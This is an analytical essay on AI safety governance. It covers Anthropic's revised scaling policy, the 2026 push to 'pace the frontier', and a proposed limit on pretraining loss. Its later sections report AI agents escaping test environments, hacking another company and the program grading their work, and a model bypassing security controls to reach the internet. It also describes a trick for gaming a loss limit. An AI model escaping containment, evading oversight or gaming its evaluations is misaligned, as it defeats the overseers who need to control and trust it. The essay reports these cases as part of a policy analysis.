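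None of the leading developers announced a pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, though he did not present this as a response to the letter. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. Musk founded a rival company, xAI, the same year. No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months, because developers needed that long to build one, not because they were showing restraint.

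The biologists' letter of 1974 succeeded partly because its signatories included the inventors of gene cloning, who were giving up their own experiments, whereas most signatories of the 2023 pause letter were asking other people to stop. The pause letter's limit was also vague, because there was no agreed way to tell before training whether a system would be more powerful than GPT-4. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement acknowledged the danger but did not commit them to stop.

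### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, the first pledge in which a leading developer stated in advance what would make it stop. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stronger protections against misuse and theft. It called the sets of protections AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. If the protections were not ready in time, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

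Anthropic enforced its Responsible Scaling Policy internally, and outsiders could criticise the company but could not compel it to follow the policy. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the policy, employees could report violations, and the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to represent the public interest.

The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. The company says in a post explaining the later revision (Anthropic 2026) that the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic activated the third level of protection in May 2025, when it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the revision, says the policy also got busy departments to cooperate on this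 when they might not have otherwise. This evidence comes from the company itself, but the protections exist, and they have a commercial cost because they sometimes block harmless requests.

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish their own frameworks and to set thresholds above which risks would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

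This was the widest agreement to a conditional halt that the industry has made, but each company set its own limits and faced no penalty for breaking them. Four more companies signed later. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a March 2026 paper by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted 12 companies with frameworks of this kind, including Anthropic.

The promises also had exceptions. Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, was broader, saying Anthropic might lower its protections if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar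 exception in April 2025.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the promise to pause whenever the company's protections fell behind. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The stronger measures it once expected to adopt by itself, such as security that could stop most government hackers from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

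In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic keeps a narrower promise to delay. It applies to models capable enough to speed up AI research dramatically, and only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second case, Anthropic would then have to contain the risk as well, or at least match its competitors' protections. Anthropic writes of both cases, "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this."

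Both the old and new policies let competitors' behaviour affect Anthropic's. Under the 2024 text, Anthropic began with strict protections and needed a reason to relax them, whereas under the new one it begins with weaker protections and needs evidence about its rivals before it must do more. That evidence will be hard to get, because companies keep much of their work secret. If there were four rivals, all of them careful, and Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, it would have evidence about all four only 24% of the time. If every company adopted the same rule, they might all be willing to take strict precautions and still not be obliged to.

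In exchange, the company promised more openness. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. If it goes ahead partly because competitors are creating similar risks anyway, it has to say so in the report, and the board and the Trust have to approve it. The reports need review by outside experts only in limited circumstances.

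Later revisions restored a little of the old language. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover. This states an intention but does not bind the company. Anthropic never paused under the old policy before dropping the commitment, though it did delay training late in 2026.

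### A broken promise or an honest revision

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

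The company also found that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove it was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this evidence was unlikely to persuade them. A single company might have been unable to provide some of the protections for later models. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that nobody can yet achieve the highest level of security against theft, and that doing so would probably require government help.

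Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. The company had an incentive to decide that a model had not crossed a threshold, because announcing that it had would have triggered expensive protections or even a pause. The same problem arises whenever the person bound by a rule also judges whether it applies, as He Jiankui did.

Critics said that Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the pledge in deciding whether to support the company, and that breaking it will make future agreements among companies and governments harder. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the debate took place, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen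 times that the policy bound the company in advance so that it could not give in to temptation later.

Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a central aim of such policies, though he wishes the original policy had not so strongly implied a unilateral commitment. He has seen few specific examples of people who made important decisions because of it. He also thinks companies should avoid rigid promises when they cannot tell in advance what the right action will be.

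Someone can defend the revision and still think the old pledge was badly made. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They saw three options for the company: stop and fall behind, use its exception while claiming that the added risk was small, or admit that it would not keep the commitment. They think the last was best, though their first reaction was rather negative. Mowshowitz agrees that abandoning the promise openly was more honest than breaking it silently later, and Habryka calls the old policy unworkable. Both still think a company should face consequences for breaking its word, even when changing course is right.

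The critics are right about the promise, though the defenders are probably right that keeping the original text would not have led to a pause. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but outsiders can put little trust in a commitment that the company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for competition. In the earlier inequality, rivals' progress had raised B, the benefit of going ahead, while S, the sanction, remained mostly bad publicity.

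Anthropic still says that the whole industry should meet the standard, but it denied that the standard binds a company acting alone. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction does not quite cover this case, but every competitor can make the same argument, so the effect could resemble that of a dispute over validity. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

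### Limits on military use

While it was revising this policy, Anthropic was also defending limits on military use of Claude. According to ASIS's *Legal Report*, it had signed a contract with the Defense Department in 2024 and renewed it in 2025 with terms that barred the department from using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use.

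Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account on a later court opinion. On 24 February, the day version 3.0 appeared, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days. President Trump also banned the whole government from using Anthropic's products.

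There is little evidence that the Pentagon's pressure caused the revision. Some people connected the two policies because their dates coincided, and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* presents the revision as following the pressure. But the revised policy concerned catastrophic risks and did not loosen either military restriction, and Karnofsky had wanted the change much sooner.

Anthropic gives different reasons for the two restrictions. It says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which makes this restriction provisional, like the norm against editing embryos for pregnancy. It opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that better technology would not remove. The Pentagon held that a private contractor should not set any limits on the military, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.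 A serious democratic argument supports this position, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But a supplier is normally free to decline a contract, and the government went much further than buying from someone else.

Anthropic sued on 9 March (Beck 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, so the case was split between two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In August she struck down one of the two designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The Pentagon replied that the company was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

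On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse expected the full court to grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

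Anthropic had kept to its restrictions throughout, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) also describes, although the company said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. This is the clearest case of an AI company accepting large losses to uphold a norm. Google gave up its weapons pledge under much less pressure. Anthropic may have expected benefits, such as loyalty from staff and from customers who dislike surveillance, but these were uncertain, while the losses were immediate.

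The refusal did less to restrain the government, because the Pentagon had several other suppliers. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days and said that it had kept similar limits. The case also shows that formal law can work against a norm, since the government used procurement law to punish a company for following one.

Mowshowitz is more hopeful about a company taking a particular stand now than about a promise to take one later. In February 2026 Anthropic's leaders knew what the Pentagon was asking for and could refuse it. The 2023 pledge required future leaders to stop at a point nobody could define precisely, with competitors close behind.

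### Normalization of deviance

Companies can also drift away from their safety standards without acting in bad faith or deciding to abandon them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

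Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They describe four causes of drift:

- pressure to produce, which makes safety work look like an obstacle
- false assurance from earlier successes
- divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from the people who decide
- overseers who grow too close to those they oversee

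They find these causes in the Challenger disaster, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator. AI companies likewise write their own safety policies, test their own models and decide whether the results are good enough.

The evidence for drift inside AI companies is suggestive. Safety researchers have resigned from several of them and complained that products came first. *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts that in 2025 Google DeepMind went weeks without publishing a safety report for its flagship model, and cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Barkett and colleagues also point to a later incident, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a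 test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

These examples show pressure and mistakes, but drift is harder to prove. A shorter test may be worse, or it may reflect better tools. Barkett and colleagues rely mainly on historical comparison with three disasters, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. The comparison leaves out organisations that drifted without a disaster, or that noticed and corrected themselves. However, a review they cite finds similar patterns in 33 studies of five industries, including aviation and health care.

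Anthropic's published record of changes to its policy shows both loosening and tightening. In 2024 it doubled the maximum time between full assessments of a model from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had left too little time for thorough testing. In May 2025, the month it activated its third level of protection, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 it stopped promising to show completely unredacted risk reports to all employees with regular clearance, and required only that at least 200 see them. Each change came with a plausible reason, but a gradual weakening of the policy would look the same from outside. Some changes strengthened the policy, such as one in April 2026 that gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

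Version 3.0 fits the theory poorly, because Vaughan's engineers did not recognise that they were lowering their standard, whereas Anthropic's leaders knew they were giving up a commitment and explained why. Normalization may matter more from now on. According to Engadget, Chris Painter, director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, praised the new reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed point at which the company must stop, each small increase in risk can look acceptable compared with the last.

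### From pledges to law

Several of the voluntary practices became legal duties. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier AI developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has similar aims. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice explains how they can comply. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three laws.

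The laws that followed the pledges are the strongest evidence that the pledges mattered beyond the companies that made them. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. This explains why the American laws mainly require companies to disclose their plans and follow them, and don't require them to pause development, which no leading company had ever done under its own policy. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its published framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

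The European code comes closer to the 2023 promise. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its serious risks acceptable. They still make that judgement themselves, but under the AI Act the European Commission can demand information and, from August 2026, impose fines.

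## The 2026 effort to slow frontier AI

Five months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, more than a thousand employees of AI companies said publicly that the world might need a way to slow the technology down. The idea became known as pacing, or slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both, by their own accounts, delayed training new models, and their chief scientists had published data that companies could use to set a common limit.

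### The July statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, so that the option would exist, but it did not call for an immediate slowdown.

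The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and several senior people at Google. Many of them ran frontier AI work themselves, unlike most signatories of the 2023 pause letter. They did not promise to stop any of that work, as the biologists of 1974 had done with theirs. They said competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

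John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher who worried privately might have assumed that people at rival companies didn't share the worry, which is hard to believe after seeing a public list of names.

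How much this helps depends on what the companies want. Suppose each of two companies gets a value of 2 from racing whatever its rival does, 3 from slowing if the rival slows too, and 0 from slowing alone. A company should then slow down if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above two-thirds, and a public statement might raise its estimate above that threshold. Now suppose racing while the rival slows is worth 4, because the racer takes the market. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and common knowledge of everyone's worries gives neither company a reason to slow down. The companies would need a way to detect and punish cheating. Schulman wanted them to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

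### Warnings and promises in September

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended), then put his own estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk.

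At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui linked the discussion to resignations, viral warnings from former researchers, and disclosures that AI agents had worked together to break out of their test environments.

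Accounts differ on what OpenAI stopped. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), a TIME article of 18 August, reports that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates a delay to September, after an internal model bypassed security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and links this to an essay by OpenAI. There may have been two halts or one long one. In either case, OpenAI stopped after a security failure, which a company with no interest in pacing might also do to repair the fault.

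Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) on 12 September. He had thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. He wrote that it had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents had sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions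 of dollars in damage. He added that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because the law makes some coordination between competitors difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights why he wanted them. Anthropic's published safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

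The US government took up part of this effort. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a White House accord on superintelligence recommended industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators, and the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had signed the 2023 pause letter, urged staff at frontier AI companies who care about safety to quit (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had already left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, October 2026).

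Employees can act as gatekeepers, as Google's did over Project Maven in 2018. But a call for only the most careful employees to leave also changes who remains. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers put safety first, and half of those 300 resign. The company loses 15% of its researchers, which may slow it, and the share who put safety first falls from 30% to about 18%. Bengio's advice works best if the people who leave are hard to replace or their departure leads voters and governments to act.

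Amodei gives the main argument for staying in the race. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, so a careful company at the frontier can reduce it, partly by setting an example for others. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrates this with rough numbers. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, and about 60% when someone else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by dropping out.

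The calculation changes if the careful company's presence makes everyone hurry. If its departure would slow rivals enough to raise their own chance of a good outcome to 85%, it should leave. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this kind of objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence encourages others to race too, and that its safety standards are inadequate even if they are the best in the industry. The argument for staying is also stronger for a company than for one of its employees, because a single resignation would not put a less careful rival in the lead.

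The evidence on recruitment is anecdotal. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits.

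If Amodei is right, reputation already moves safety-minded researchers between frontier companies, but it does not reduce the number who work on frontier AI. Finding out whether Bengio's kind of stigma has any effect would require figures on refused job offers and departures from before and after September. The July statement is evidence against such an effect, since more than a thousand people were worried enough to sign it while still working in the industry.

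### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

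The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Senior people at Google and Meta had signed the July statement, but only as individuals, without committing their employers to anything. The US government's absence matters more because the July signatories had asked it to support the international effort.

### A limit on how well models predict text

Companies that want to slow down together have to agree on what to limit. On 22 November Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −log p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a loss of 0.69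 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half.

Pachocki published the loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code held out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026, at a rate of about 0.156 a year.

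Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central part of the proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects models to become better at noticing when someone is testing them. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. At the recent rate, loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in less than seven weeks, compared with about eleven months at the earlier rate.

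Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company for publishing the figures and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve, writing that he was "responding in kind".

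The two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −log p values that add up to 70 for each. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, so the second seems to be far past a limit that the first has just reached. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would solve this, and OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would be easy. Davidmanheim still thought a company acting in good faith would not have left others to explain why its rule needed adjusting to be fair.

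A harder problem is that loss reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

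Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but says a complete pacing system would have to make up for its drawbacks as a limit. Lorica describes two drawbacks that Anthropic raised. Companies under a loss limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a company might cheat on the limit Pachocki proposed. It could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z because it gives zero probability to every token containing that letter. The model's measured loss on ordinary text would then be infinite, so it would appear to be far from the limit. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate changes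 to the training method. Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would judge such cases.

Researchers could also keep finding better methods that went unused under the limit. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. They still think a limit on loss would help, because it would gain time and companies could improve the rule later.

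### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and protection against theft than it then had. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

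Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's delay of its training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model understates the effect a little. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run can use better methods when it starts and recover most of the lost time. If this is right, the delay is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to accept a setback than that the frontier has slowed. The size of the setback is also uncertain, because releasing a product later may hurt the company commercially without delaying its research much.

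Lifland rates another step that Amodei announced more highly. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable. The wait is an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law should eventually require 60 to 90 days. It would apply to each such model, whereas the delay to pretraining happens only once. If a new model took 60 days to build with the help of the previous one, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days, and a company would produce about a fifth fewer generations a year.

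Lifland's model predicts shorter delays than a simple cycle might suggest. Applying the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. He stresses that all these estimates are highly uncertain.

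### What outsiders could check

The table separates the main announcements from what the companies had done by early December and what anyone else could confirm.

| Step | Announced | Done | Open to outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training halt | A delay after a security failure | Stopped some frontier training, on dates that differ between reports | Little beyond the company's account |
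| Paris Call | Outside testing and shared incident alerts | Six countries and ten companies signed | Who signed, but there are no deadlines to check |
| Common limits on loss | A proposal with no agreed limit | Both companies published their curves | The curves, but not the private code behind OpenAI's |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Under way, by the company's account | Nothing directly |
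| Waiting period | 14 days, as an experiment | Too early to judge | Nothing directly |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic's commitment in September | Work begun at Anthropic, pilot announced at OpenAI | Whatever the evaluators can publish |

A delay in training is easy to fake. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was using its computers for reinforcement learning, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would expose a deception.

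That reply depends on how willing insiders are to speak. If 200 employees know the truth and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance that anyone does falls to about 18%. The scientists who knew about He Jiankui's experiment kept quiet, though several disapproved. AI employees have more reason to speak up, since many have already criticised their employers publicly, but they also risk losing well-paid jobs.

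Embedded evaluators are the best answer so far, because they could see whether a training run had started. Amodei wants them to examine the training process as well as finished models, report incidents, and verify that a company keeps its commitments. He says Anthropic has begun working with some. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apollo has announced a pilot towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them if the evaluators became inconvenient, but Amodei's proposals for legislation would make them compulsory.

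### Self-interest and continued racing

Sceptics can argue that the companies' calls to slow down serve their own interests. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A common limit could suit the companies already in front, since it would slow the race while they led. OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time of its halt and its talk of a wider pause. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of its Astra model had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

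A company can act from self-interest and still have a valid concern. The gene therapy industry had commercial reasons to oppose gene-edited babies, but its opposition was still useful. Some of the steps also required real sacrifices. OpenAI gave its rivals information, and RogerDearnaley notes that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. Motive matters more for limits that nobody has agreed on yet, since a company might support only those that hurt its rivals more than itself.

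The objection that the companies are still racing is stronger. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The limits would change over time, and companies could pass each threshold by showing that their safeguards were sufficient. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

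That goes too far, because a threshold that a company could not pass without proof of safety would be a real limit. But neither Altman and Brockman's essay nor Pachocki's proposal had led to an agreed threshold or a body to decide what counted as proof.

Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology will bring great benefits. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland replies that making them that small would probably take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, and therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it slowly only if negotiations failed.

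They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. If a year or two of extra work would be enough, a few American companies could gain that time by slowing down together without losing their lead. If alignment would take ten years, delays of a few weeks would help mainly by giving companies practice at holding back.

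## Whether norms can restrain frontier AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed training, but only briefly and on terms they set themselves. Frontier AI developers would be much more tempted to break a norm that restrained them for years. Frontier AI meets some of the conditions that helped earlier norms last but falls far short of others, so whether a norm would last depends heavily on exactly what it forbids.

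### Conditions in favour

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a small group is far more likely than a large one to keep a norm for a decade without anyone breaking it. This advantage exists only at the frontier, because the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that matching GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later, a fall of about 70 percent a year. At that rate, a rival could match a $1 billion model for about $27 million after three years. A norm against all models with a particular dangerous ability would therefore soon have to restrain many laboratories, while a norm covering only the most advanced models would still apply to a few companies.

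Frontier AI developers depend on researchers who are hard to replace. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites a report that Meta hired one researcher away from Apple for more than $200 million. Their scarcity gives these researchers bargaining power, and many care what their peers think, as Google found in 2018. But such high pay makes it expensive to resign on principle, and researchers will lose bargaining power as AI takes over their work. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies.

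There are even fewer chip suppliers. Felstead notes that TSMC of Taiwan has a near monopoly on advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has one on the machines that print their finest patterns. A customer refused by these two would have almost no other supplier. So far, chip companies have turned away Chinese buyers because export controls require it, not because they disapprove. The big cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would also be awkwardly placed to refuse AI developers, since Google trains frontier models itself and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in companies that do.

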